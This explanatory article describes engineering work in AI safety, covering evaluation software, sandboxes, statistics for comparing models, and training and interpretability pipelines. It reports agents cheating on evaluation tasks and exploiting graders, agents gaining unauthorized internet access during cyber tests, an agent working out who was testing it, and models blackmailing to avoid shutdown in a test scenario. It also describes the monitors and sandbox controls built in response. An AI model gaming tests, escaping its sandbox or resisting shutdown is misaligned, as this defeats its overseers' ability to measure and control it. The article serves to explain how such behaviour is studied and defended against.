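# Research and software engineers in AI safety organizations

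## What are research engineers and software engineers in AI safety?

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. These harms include criminals using an AI model to break into computers and a future system acting outside anyone's control. Much of the research consists of experiments on AI models, and these experiments need a lot of software. Research engineers build and run that software and often help design the experiments. Software engineers, who usually have no background in machine learning research, build the tools and services that researchers rely on.

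Research engineers and software engineers in AI safety work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and at nonprofits, government institutes, universities and some smaller companies. The field is young. The careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated in *AI safety technical research* that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022, but the field has grown quickly since.

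### Models, training and the machines they run on

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a modern AI model learns its rules from examples, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Training searches for good values for these weights. The training software gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. The model also computes many temporary numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Activations change with every input, while the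 weights stay fixed once training ends.

Large language models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from text, at first by predicting what comes next in it. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations at once. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as reading radiology images. In reinforcement learning, also part of this later stage, the model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and the training software changes the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

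A GPU cluster is a set of linked machines containing GPUs, together with the software that divides work among them and decides whose job runs next. Some safety experiments don't need a cluster because they use models small enough to fit on a single GPU. Google DeepMind's safety team acknowledged in a February 2025 hiring post that outside tools are faster than the company's own for this kind of research. Experiments that run on many GPUs need infrastructure that is more complicated and harder to use, which partly explains why research teams want engineers.

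An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might count the security holes a model finds in a program. Another might check whether the model will help a user write a suicide note. Rohin Shah, the head of Google DeepMind's safety team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the company tests for this before any launch. If the model has to run code during a test, engineers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its actions should not affect anything outside.

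Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* compares the team's work to doing biology with microscopes the team has to build itself, or to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

### Why safety research became experimental

80,000 Hours places technical safety research on a spectrum from theoretical to empirical. People at the theoretical end reason about how future systems might behave, often by proving theorems or building formal frameworks. People at the empirical end work directly with existing models to find risks and test remedies.

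Large language models greatly expanded empirical AI safety research by giving researchers something to test. The worry that an AI might deceive the people overseeing it, for example, is easier to study now that models can hold a conversation, write code and carry out tasks. Experiments are also hard to avoid, because nobody wrote the rules these models follow, and reading a model's source code won't show what it will do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Anthropic describes AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science.

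In one sample project from Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, researchers train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques, then test how well it does so. Most of the work is engineering. Someone has to prepare training data or a scoring rule that rewards subversion, get the training to run on a cluster without crashing, apply the safety technique, write an evaluation that can distinguish successful subversion from a fluke, and store the results so that a colleague can repeat the experiment.

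Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that conceptual arguments about future systems drive much of their team's work at Google DeepMind, more than the behavior of current models does, but they still expect their researchers to be fairly skilled engineers.

### What the job titles mean

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, recruited for research scientists and research engineers in a single 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which distinguishes the two roles unusually clearly. A research scientist proposes and designs experiments, analyzes the results and sees them through to a written report. A research engineer builds the systems that make this work possible and fast, by scaling up experiments, automating steps and fixing infrastructure. Scientists must write good research proposals, find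 the flaws in other people's safety claims, and have research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Engineers must write production-quality Python, have worked with language models at scale, and understand what scientists need. The institute also welcomes people anywhere between the two.

Software engineers work less directly on research questions than research engineers do. For its *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* job, Anthropic wants at least five years of software engineering experience and a record of building applications that people like to use, but it requires no machine learning or research experience. The engineer builds tools for researchers, including interfaces for collecting human feedback on model outputs and systems for launching and monitoring experiments.

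"Infrastructure engineer" is a narrower label, for someone who looks after the machines and the layer of software just above them. In a listing for such work, the AI Security Institute wanted experience with cloud computing, Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines) and Slurm (a scheduler that queues jobs on a cluster). The label overlaps with the other two, and many people who do this work have the job title "software engineer" or "research engineer".

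Some employers avoid these distinctions by using the title "member of technical staff". An earlier Anthropic careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, gave that title to both research and engineering hires, on the grounds that large models had dissolved the old boundary between the two. The current page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still says that engineers do lots of research, researchers do lots of engineering, and every Anthropic paper has engineers among its authors, often as first author. These are recruiting pages, so their claims deserve some skepticism. The earlier page also conceded that candidates fall into two clear clusters, strong in engineering or strong in research, and that Anthropic had built its interviews around the split. Anthropic still advertises for research engineers and software engineers separately, so the boundary seems to have softened more in the work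 itself than in hiring. Farquhar and Shah describe something similar at Google DeepMind, where they think of every role as "member of technical staff" but expect most people to lean toward engineering or science.

With boundaries this loose, a job title alone reveals little about the work. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, recruits for both roles in one advertisement, *Research Engineer/Scientist*, and decides during the hiring process which one suits the candidate. It looks for several papers at top machine learning conferences or meaningful research at a leading lab. The person it hires will run experiments from start to finish and write them up. Its separate advertisement, *Research Scientist*, describes the job in almost the same words.

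Anthropic's interpretability team also hires "research engineers", but it wants five to ten or more years of software experience and only some experience contributing to AI research. Its sample projects include a tool that lets researchers inspect a language model's internals, and a pipeline that collects and shuffles petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of activations. A research engineer on Anthropic's Model Evaluations team leads the design of the platform the company uses to test its models. A doctoral student with three good papers and no industry job would suit the Center for AI Safety but probably not the interpretability team, and the reverse is true of an engineer with ten years of work on large distributed systems and a little research experience.

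### Where engineers work

80,000 Hours divides the employers into companies, academia and independent nonprofits. Government institutes and companies that sell safety products belong on the list too.

- **Frontier labs.** Google DeepMind's safety team had, as of early 2025, a small engineering group of its own that looked after infrastructure for the team's researchers, on top of the tooling that Google provides to everyone.
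- **Nonprofits.** Besides its own experiments, the Center for AI Safety runs a large computing cluster for academic safety researchers around the world, as it mentions in Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2025)*.
- **Government institutes.** The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* works on Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for evaluations. One sample task is to debug Inspect in the middle of testing a frontier model, because the lab has changed the software through which outsiders reach it.
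- **University groups.** A professor usually leads the research, and students write much of the code. Dedicated engineering posts are easier to find at research institutes close to the universities. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has advertised for a researcher with a record of delivering working research software.
- **Companies that sell safety tools.** An engineer at one of these might build a filter that detects and blocks harmful inputs and outputs, and then keep it fast and accurate enough that customers leave it switched on.

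### Research leads and contributors

Research roles also divide into leads and contributors, a distinction separate from job title. A research lead proposes projects, sets the direction and manages a team, while a contributor concentrates on carrying out the research. According to 80,000 Hours, leads program less and need stronger research taste and a better grasp of theory. The vast majority of leads have a doctorate. Contributors to empirical work need to be very good at programming, and many are engineers.

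How much say an engineer has in choosing projects depends on the employer. At the Center for AI Safety, the Research Director selects and prioritizes projects, and staff have substantial freedom in how they pursue them. Google DeepMind's safety team said in 2025 that its members mostly chose their own topics, so an engineer there could start a project if they convinced Shah that it had a plausible route to making AI safer and could find enough collaborators to keep it moving. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called that number completely made up.

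### Researching a safety method and putting it into a product

Frontier labs also separate finding out whether a safety method works from building it into the model that customers use. MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that these are distinct roles. It based this conclusion on impressions from the interviews rather than a count, but the labs' job advertisements support it. Anthropic's Alignment Science team runs exploratory experiments, many of them about models that do not exist yet. The engineer in Anthropic's advertisement for *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* takes a newly pre-trained model through every later stage of training until it is the Claude that users talk to, and may have to deal with incidents at short notice, including on weekends.

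The production job is hard because all of a model's behavior comes from one set of weights, a problem that isn't particular to safety. If engineers train a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, the training changes weights that the model also uses for a student's chemistry homework. It may then start refusing the homework too, or get worse at something nobody thought to check. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini, Google's main model, has to satisfy probably a hundred requirements at once, including following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve one of them affects others in ways the team did not anticipate.

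Before the company adopts a safety method that worked in a research paper, engineers have to show that it still works in the full training process and doesn't make the model worse in other ways, such as in coding ability or factual accuracy. If it does, they adjust the method and train again. Shah says this takes so long that the company can make only a few such changes at a time, even when its safety team has many more in mind. He advises outsiders who propose a method to spell out exactly what the company should do and why it won't hurt anything else.

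Some safety measures avoid the problem by not changing the model's weights. A filter outside the model can target particular prompts, and engineers can update it far more easily than the weights, though Shah cautions that filters will not solve everything.

The two tracks overlap. Anthropic expects its production engineers to do some research, and Google DeepMind set up a subteam, Applied Interpretability, to make production models safer using methods for reading a model's internals. Shah said in December 2025 that his Google DeepMind team had come to need people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it, which in practice meant more software engineering relative to machine learning research. Seven months later, he and Farquhar expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into implementation.

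## How do engineers build and run an evaluation of an AI model?

Many evaluations now test AI agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. The published result is often a single number, such as the percentage of tasks the agent completed. Producing it takes a lot of software, and a mistake in that software can change the number.

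The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two years building evaluation software and released a guide to it, the Engineering Playbook, in June 2026. AISI wrote that teams rarely document this work and that each builds the software from scratch. The Playbook divides the work into five layers.

| Layer | What engineers build |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | The tasks, the code that puts them to a model, and the scorer |
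| Isolate | The sandboxes where the agent's commands run |
| Connect | A gateway to the companies that provide the models, with records of use and control over costs |
| Run | The platform researchers work from, including machines, data and computing power |
| Scale | Systems for running the largest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on supercomputers |

Suppose a safety team wants to know how well two models can repair security flaws in small programs. It prepares 200 tasks. In each one, the model receives a program with a known flaw and must return a repaired version.

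### Writing the tasks and the scorer

AISI released Inspect, its software for the Evaluate layer, in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, one or more solvers, and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with a prompt in one column and the right answer, or instructions for grading, in another. Solvers turn each prompt into a final answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply, while others prompt the model to criticize its own draft or let it work as an agent. The scorer then grades the final answer.

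One example in the documentation for AISI's *Inspect* tests whether a model can keep track of what people in a story believe. The model reads that Hannah moved a sweater to the pantry and has to say where she will look for it. Models can phrase the answer in many ways, so a second model grades it. The code is about a dozen lines long. An engineer with access to another company's model can run the same test on it by changing the model's name in a command.

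In the security evaluation, the solver is an agent that can run code and edit files. The scorer runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set attacks the repaired program to check that the security hole is gone, and the other checks that the program still works. Without the second set, an agent could get full marks by deleting the feature that contained the hole. Cheating is common. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in every one of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

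Engineers also have to check that each task is possible, because the final score doesn't distinguish a broken task from a hard one. They can ask a person to attempt the task in the same environment, which Inspect supports, or look for a strong model that succeeds. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how this works for Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made evaluations. Contributors write automated tests for every custom scorer and tool, and someone reads the logs to confirm that a frontier model or a human can finish the tasks.

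Most evaluations in the collection come from published papers, so contributors also run a frontier model on part of each evaluation and compare its score with the original result. They investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because papers often leave out settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and because some of the original code has bugs.

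### Building the sandbox

The agent's commands run inside a sandbox, while Inspect stays outside it. The model proposes a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, this means nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. Keeping Inspect outside the sandbox also lets engineers keep the passwords for the model provider's service out of the agent's reach.

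Under AISI's guidance, engineers choose a level of isolation on three scales: which tools the agent gets, how hard it would be for the agent to take over the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. An agent that only answers questions needs little isolation, but one that writes and runs its own programs needs much more.

Engineers usually choose either a container or a virtual machine to host the evaluation environment. A container has its own files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, so code that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds a barrier between the code and the host machine, but it generally starts more slowly and uses more memory. AISI's toolkit supports containers on a single machine or across a cluster, and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

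METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, built its platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. Hawk's sandboxes start with no internet access. At the stricter of its two isolation levels, whoever sets up the evaluation has to specify what the agent may reach, and Hawk won't start a run if it can't apply every control. METR warns that some model providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on the provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. It advises engineers to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

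Strong isolation can distort the test. METR's *Isolation Levels* lists side effects such as browsers that need special settings and older 32-bit programs that will not run. On one locked-down setting, a loop ran about 35 programs a second, one after another, compared with about 410 on an open setting. An agent could write a correct fix and still run out of time because the program compiled too slowly.

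Engineers also have to consider what an agent can learn from inside its sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, a timeline of some of its research and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures. Such leaks matter for security, and they can also affect the evaluation's result, because a model with information about who is testing it may behave differently.

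### Running thousands of attempts

Testing two models once on each of 200 tasks takes only 400 runs, but testing ten models five times on each task takes 10,000. If the agent calls its model 50 times per run, those runs require half a million calls.

Most of these calls go to the companies that own the models, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Each company's API is a little different, so Inspect includes code for the main ones to save researchers from dealing with the differences. The Connect layer routes all calls through a gateway, where an organization can see who is using which model and how much it costs.

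AI companies limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Inspect runs many attempts at once, and an engineer adjusts the number to stay just under the limit. If the company rejects a request anyway, the software should wait and try again, because giving up would end the run and make the agent seem to have failed the task. Engineers can save money by caching, or storing a model's reply and reusing it when the same request comes up again. They have to switch caching off for repeated attempts at a task, because a stored reply is not a new attempt.

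Without a limit on running time or text output, an agent that gets stuck could run up a huge bill, but the limit also affects what the evaluation measures. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on computing power changed how capable agents appeared to be and how hard a task they could solve. A published score therefore means little without the limits used. Engineers also need to record how long each run spent waiting for a busy cluster or a slow API, or the agent will lose points for delays it didn't cause.

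METR recommends launching one small run and checking its logs before starting the rest, because most configuration errors show up only when an evaluation starts. With open-weight models, a team can avoid the companies' limits by hosting the model itself. The team then has to spread a very large model across many GPUs and keep it running, which is the work of the Scale layer.

### Reading the logs

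Inspect keeps a log of each run. Engineers read the logs to find agents that failed because something broke and agents that passed by cheating.

Suppose that on the first count, Model A succeeds in 110 of 200 runs (55%) and Model B in 100 (50%). Engineers then find in the logs that 12 of Model B's runs crashed because the sandbox failed, and that the software counted them as failures. Those 12 runs account for 6 percentage points, more than the gap between the models. If Model B would have solved all 12 tasks, it would score 56%, ahead of Model A.

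Leaving out the crashed runs would give Model B 100 out of 188, or 53%. That is fair only if the crashes happened at random. Long runs have more chances to crash, and hard tasks tend to take longer, so leaving out crashes can remove the hardest tasks from a model's score. It is better to fix the fault and rerun the 12 tasks.

Some crashes are harder to classify. Under one of METR's settings, the platform shuts down a virtual machine that uses too much memory. The engineer may have set the limit too low, or the agent may have written a program that wastes memory, in which case the failure is the agent's. A team should decide how to treat such cases before it knows which model will benefit from the decision.

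Evaluators can't read thousands of long logs in full, so AISI has released two tools to help. Inspect Scout helps them analyze large sets of transcripts. Transect helps them follow an agent's work, find the parts that deserve a closer look, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Working out whether the gap is real

Suppose Model B fails the 12 tasks again when the team reruns them, so the scores stay at 55% for Model A and 50% for Model B. Model A did better on these 200 tasks, but the team wants to know whether it is better at repairing programs in general. Another 200 tasks would have produced somewhat different scores.

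Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error (SE) of a score is an estimate of how much it would typically vary from one sample to another. If an agent either passes or fails each of *n* tasks, and *p* is the share it passes, then:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

This gives 3.52 percentage points for Model A and 3.54 for Model B. The simplest way to compare the models is to treat their scores as independent and combine the two errors:

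SE (unpaired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = √( 3.52² + 3.54² ) ≈ 4.99 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The gap is therefore 5 points plus or minus about 9.8, or from −4.8 to +14.8, so Model B could still be the better model. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 765 tasks.

The unpaired formula ignores the fact that both models took the same tasks. If the sample happened to contain many easy tasks, both scores would go up and the gap would change much less. The paired formula takes this into account by comparing the models task by task. For each task *i*, let *dᵢ* be Model A's score minus Model B's. It is +1 if only Model A succeeds, −1 if only Model B succeeds, and 0 if they do equally well. With *d̄* as the average of these differences:

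SE (paired) = √( [ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ] / n )

Suppose the results break down like this:

| | Model B succeeds | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A succeeds** | 95 | 15 |
| **Model A fails** | 5 | 85 |

The average difference is (15 − 5)/200, or 5 points, as before. The sum in the formula is 19.5, so the standard error is √(19.5/199/200), or about 2.2 points. The gap is now 5 points plus or minus about 4.3, a range of 0.7 to 9.3, so the evidence favors Model A.

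Pairing shrinks the margin this much only because the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If Model A had succeeded on 50 tasks that Model B failed, and Model B on 40 that Model A failed, the gap would still be 5 points, but the margin would be about 9.3, barely smaller than the unpaired margin. The correlation between the models' scores in the table above is 0.8. In Miller's invented example results, correlations range from 0.37 to 0.64. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin here would be about 6.9 points, so the interval would include zero.

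An outsider who has only the two overall scores can't do the paired calculation. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations whenever they compare models.

Grouped tasks cause another problem. If the 200 tasks consisted of 40 programs with five flaws each, an agent that understood one program well would probably do well on all five tasks for that program, so the evaluation would contain less information than one with 200 unrelated tasks. Miller gives a formula that corrects for this. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for Anthropic models was three times the uncorrected one.

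Running each task several times reduces the error that comes from a model's inconsistency. In one of Miller's examples, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, attempting every task twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and attempting it four times cuts it by half. More attempts can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. AISI's tool optstop helps engineers decide when to stop by continuing only where the results remain uncertain.

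The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the 5% check that Abbas and colleagues use for Inspect Evals. Contributors often test a random subset of tasks to save money. On 100 tasks with a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so if the threshold means percentage points, a correct copy would fail the check by chance about a third of the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small subsets add noise.

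Inspect calculates the basic standard error automatically, but it can't check whether the tasks were a fair sample. Engineers tend to choose tasks that they can build and score, and none of these formulas corrects for that.

### Why isolation became a larger part of the job in 2026

When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, it worried mainly that an agent might accidentally damage the evaluators' own infrastructure. In 2026, agents under test at several organizations affected outside systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations. It later disclosed some less serious actions on real websites, which had minimal impact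 according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests because real attackers have it too. Teams now have to justify granting it. AISI's engineers have also built tighter controls over what agents can reach and added monitoring that can flag or block an action during an evaluation. The institute has reassessed how it designs evaluations, including whether agents can solve each task by the intended route. Several teams worked on these changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its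 evaluations by October 1.

Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

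Anthropic's engineers then built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious, to watch for agents that aggressively probe their environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber evaluations to stronger sandboxes.

Outside organizations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have a list of practices to follow. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model's API, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task as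 intended often look for other ways to finish it.

Engineers now also have to word the prompt carefully. Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access," because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network in a way that makes the statement false.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set, so it widened the search to about 481 million. It filtered these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the four already known, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

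In October Anthropic cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). OpenAI has also built offline environments for training and testing its models, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

These changes make evaluations harder to interpret. An agent without internet access can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may understate what it could do outside the evaluation. AISI hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism. Live monitoring also adds a new kind of unfinished run, one that the monitor stopped. If the monitor mistakenly stops Model B more often than Model A, and the team counts those runs as failures, Model B loses points as it did from the 12 crashes.

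## What engineering do training and interpretability experiments need?

In a training experiment, unlike an evaluation, researchers change the model to see whether a safety method works. In an interpretability experiment, they record the model's activations to see how it produces its answers. Both kinds of experiment need a pipeline, a series of programs that each work on the output of the one before, so a mistake in an early program can waste days of computing.

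Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of training would stop this, and its description of the setup shows that much of the work goes into the data.

### Making the training data

The team first tried training on situations like those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. One model played the AI in each scenario, and a second model removed the transcripts in which the first took the unethical option. About 10,000 transcripts remained, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Filtering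 with the model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning worked even less well, probably because that model was also a poor judge of these situations.

The team then generated new responses with instructions added to the prompt, for example to work openly within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to include reasoning about ethics, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

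Only 3 million tokens of a different kind of data worked equally well. In these conversations, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Claude did most of the writing, in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it.
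5. Generate a response, with extra instructions in the prompt.
6. Rewrite the response to fit the relevant section of the constitution more closely.

To find out which steps mattered, the team left out one step at a time and trained a new model on each result. The rate was 2% without step 4, which is within the margin of error, and 19% without step 6. Someone trying to save money could easily have cut step 6 and concluded that the method was useless.

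Making the data varied also takes work, because a model given the same request thousands of times tends to repeat itself. For another dataset, of documents about the constitution, Claude listed about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. The instructions banned names that Claude overused, such as Chen and Sarah.

### Training the model and comparing it with a control

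The training software processes the transcripts in batches. For each token it calculates a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is 50% and 0.11 if *p* is 90%. The software then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Engineers usually leave the user's messages out of the average so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them.

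In reinforcement learning the pipeline becomes a loop, because the updated model generates the next batch of responses for the grader. Engineers have to keep sending the latest weights to the machines that generate responses. They also have to watch the grader, because the model can learn to exploit any grading mistake that raises its score. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their data comparisons on fixed transcripts because this let them try more variants.

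The software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and whatever else it needs to continue from the same place. Checkpoints also let researchers test the model partway through training. The Anthropic team prepared four versions of a small Claude model, training three on documents about the constitution and keeping the fourth as a control. The team then put all four through the same reinforcement learning and tested them along the way. The three kept their advantage over the control.

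A control is only useful if it differs from the other runs in one respect, and it is easy to change two things at once. A better dataset may also be a bigger one, for example, so the team repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results. It also used models that had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the published scenario couldn't have been in their pre-training data. The smaller sets of constitution documents, however, were not random samples of the larger ones, so comparing them slightly mixes the effect of size with the effect of content.

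Training a model on data that resembles a test can make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Engineers therefore need to track where each piece of training data came from and keep some tests that differ substantially from it.

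### How runs fail

Some failures stop the run, such as a broken GPU, a full disk, or a batch of long documents that needs more memory than the machine has. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports a training run that took 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. A crash just before the end would have lost all of that work without checkpoints, but at most 8 GPU-hours with hourly checkpoints. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the whole run costs about $400, so for an experiment of this size the lost day probably matters more than the money.

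Other failures let the run finish and produce a believable number. If an engineer forgets to delete the extra instructions from the prompts, the model is trained to behave well when told to, and the experiment no longer tests what it should. The experiment is also invalid if the control loads the wrong checkpoint or the software mistakenly includes the user's messages in the loss. These errors tend to do more harm than crashes because the team may spend weeks building on a false result. Teams usually guard against them by reading samples of the data exactly as the model receives it, and by rerunning an old experiment with a known result after each change to the code.

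### Collecting and storing activations

An interpretability pipeline often starts by running a large amount of text through a model and recording the activations at one point inside it. Suppose the text has a billion tokens and the model has 4,096 activations per token at that point, stored in 2 bytes each:

1,000,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 terabytes

That is for one layer. A model with 32 layers would need about 262 terabytes. The text takes only about 2 gigabytes, at the 2 bytes per token given in *Llama Scope* (2024), which studied a model of this width.

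Google DeepMind's researchers stored far more for *Gemma Scope* (2024). Recording activations for 8 billion tokens at 4 bytes per number took about 110 terabytes for a single point in a 9-billion-parameter model. Covering every layer of that model and a smaller one took about 19 petabytes. The researchers wanted to be able to retrain at any time, and they calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost less than a tenth as much as generating them once more.

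*Llama Scope* had less storage space and saved no activations permanently. The language model filled a temporary buffer with activations, training used half of them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer.

The random order matters because neighboring tokens come from the same document and tend to share a topic. A batch taken from one cookbook would push the training toward recipes. Shuffling everything at once is difficult when the data is much too large for any machine's memory, so engineers often shuffle one portion at a time. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a buffer of a million tokens, which mixed the documents well enough. At 8,192 bytes per token, that buffer takes about 8 gigabytes and fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

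### Training a sparse autoencoder

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it contributes to many unrelated concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of many activations, and that a model can hold more of these directions than it has activations. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network trained to find these directions. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list of them, called features.

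Let *x* be the activations for one token. The first layer calculates how strongly each feature *i* is active, and the second adds up the features' directions *dᵢ* to rebuild *x*:

*fᵢ*(*x*) = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) *dᵢ*

Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and *d* to minimize, on average over the data:

Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*(*x*) ‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so the network uses only a few at a time. Researchers choose λ to balance the two.

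Anthropic's interpretability team had already shown that this worked on a tiny one-layer model, but many people doubted it would work on a large one. In 2024 the team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to security flaws in code or to deception. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

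About 65% of the largest autoencoder's 34 million features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% for the smallest autoencoder. That still left about 12 million working features, but the team had used compute to train all 34 million.

### *Scaling Monosemanticity* as an engineering project

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but on a model with 4,096 activations per token, an autoencoder with 34 million features would have about 275 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, the weights would take up 550 gigabytes, more than any single GPU of the time could hold.

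The paper ends with a list of contributions, starting with infrastructure. Adly Templeton split the autoencoder across several chips. He and Tom Conerly expanded the collection of activations and sped up data loading. Jonathan Marcus, with Conerly's help, built a shuffle that could handle the larger dataset. Marcus also built the core of a system for running many cluster jobs that depended on one another. Brian Chen and Adam Pearce built the web pages researchers used to look at features.

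The list also credits people for maintenance, which papers rarely mention. Templeton and Conerly were mainly responsible for responding when automated tests failed, and Templeton organized a code cleanup that most of the team joined. Conerly argued for regularly training a standard set of autoencoders so the team would notice if a code change had made the results worse.

The list doesn't give job titles, so it can't show how many of these people Anthropic had hired as engineers, but it does show that the same people did both kinds of work. Templeton and Conerly, the two authors the paper marks as core contributors, built infrastructure and ran many of the experiments that improved the method. One of the bigger improvements was the factor ‖*dᵢ*‖ in the loss above. Trenton Bricken proposed it, and Conerly and Templeton confirmed that it helped.

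### Saving space without changing the result

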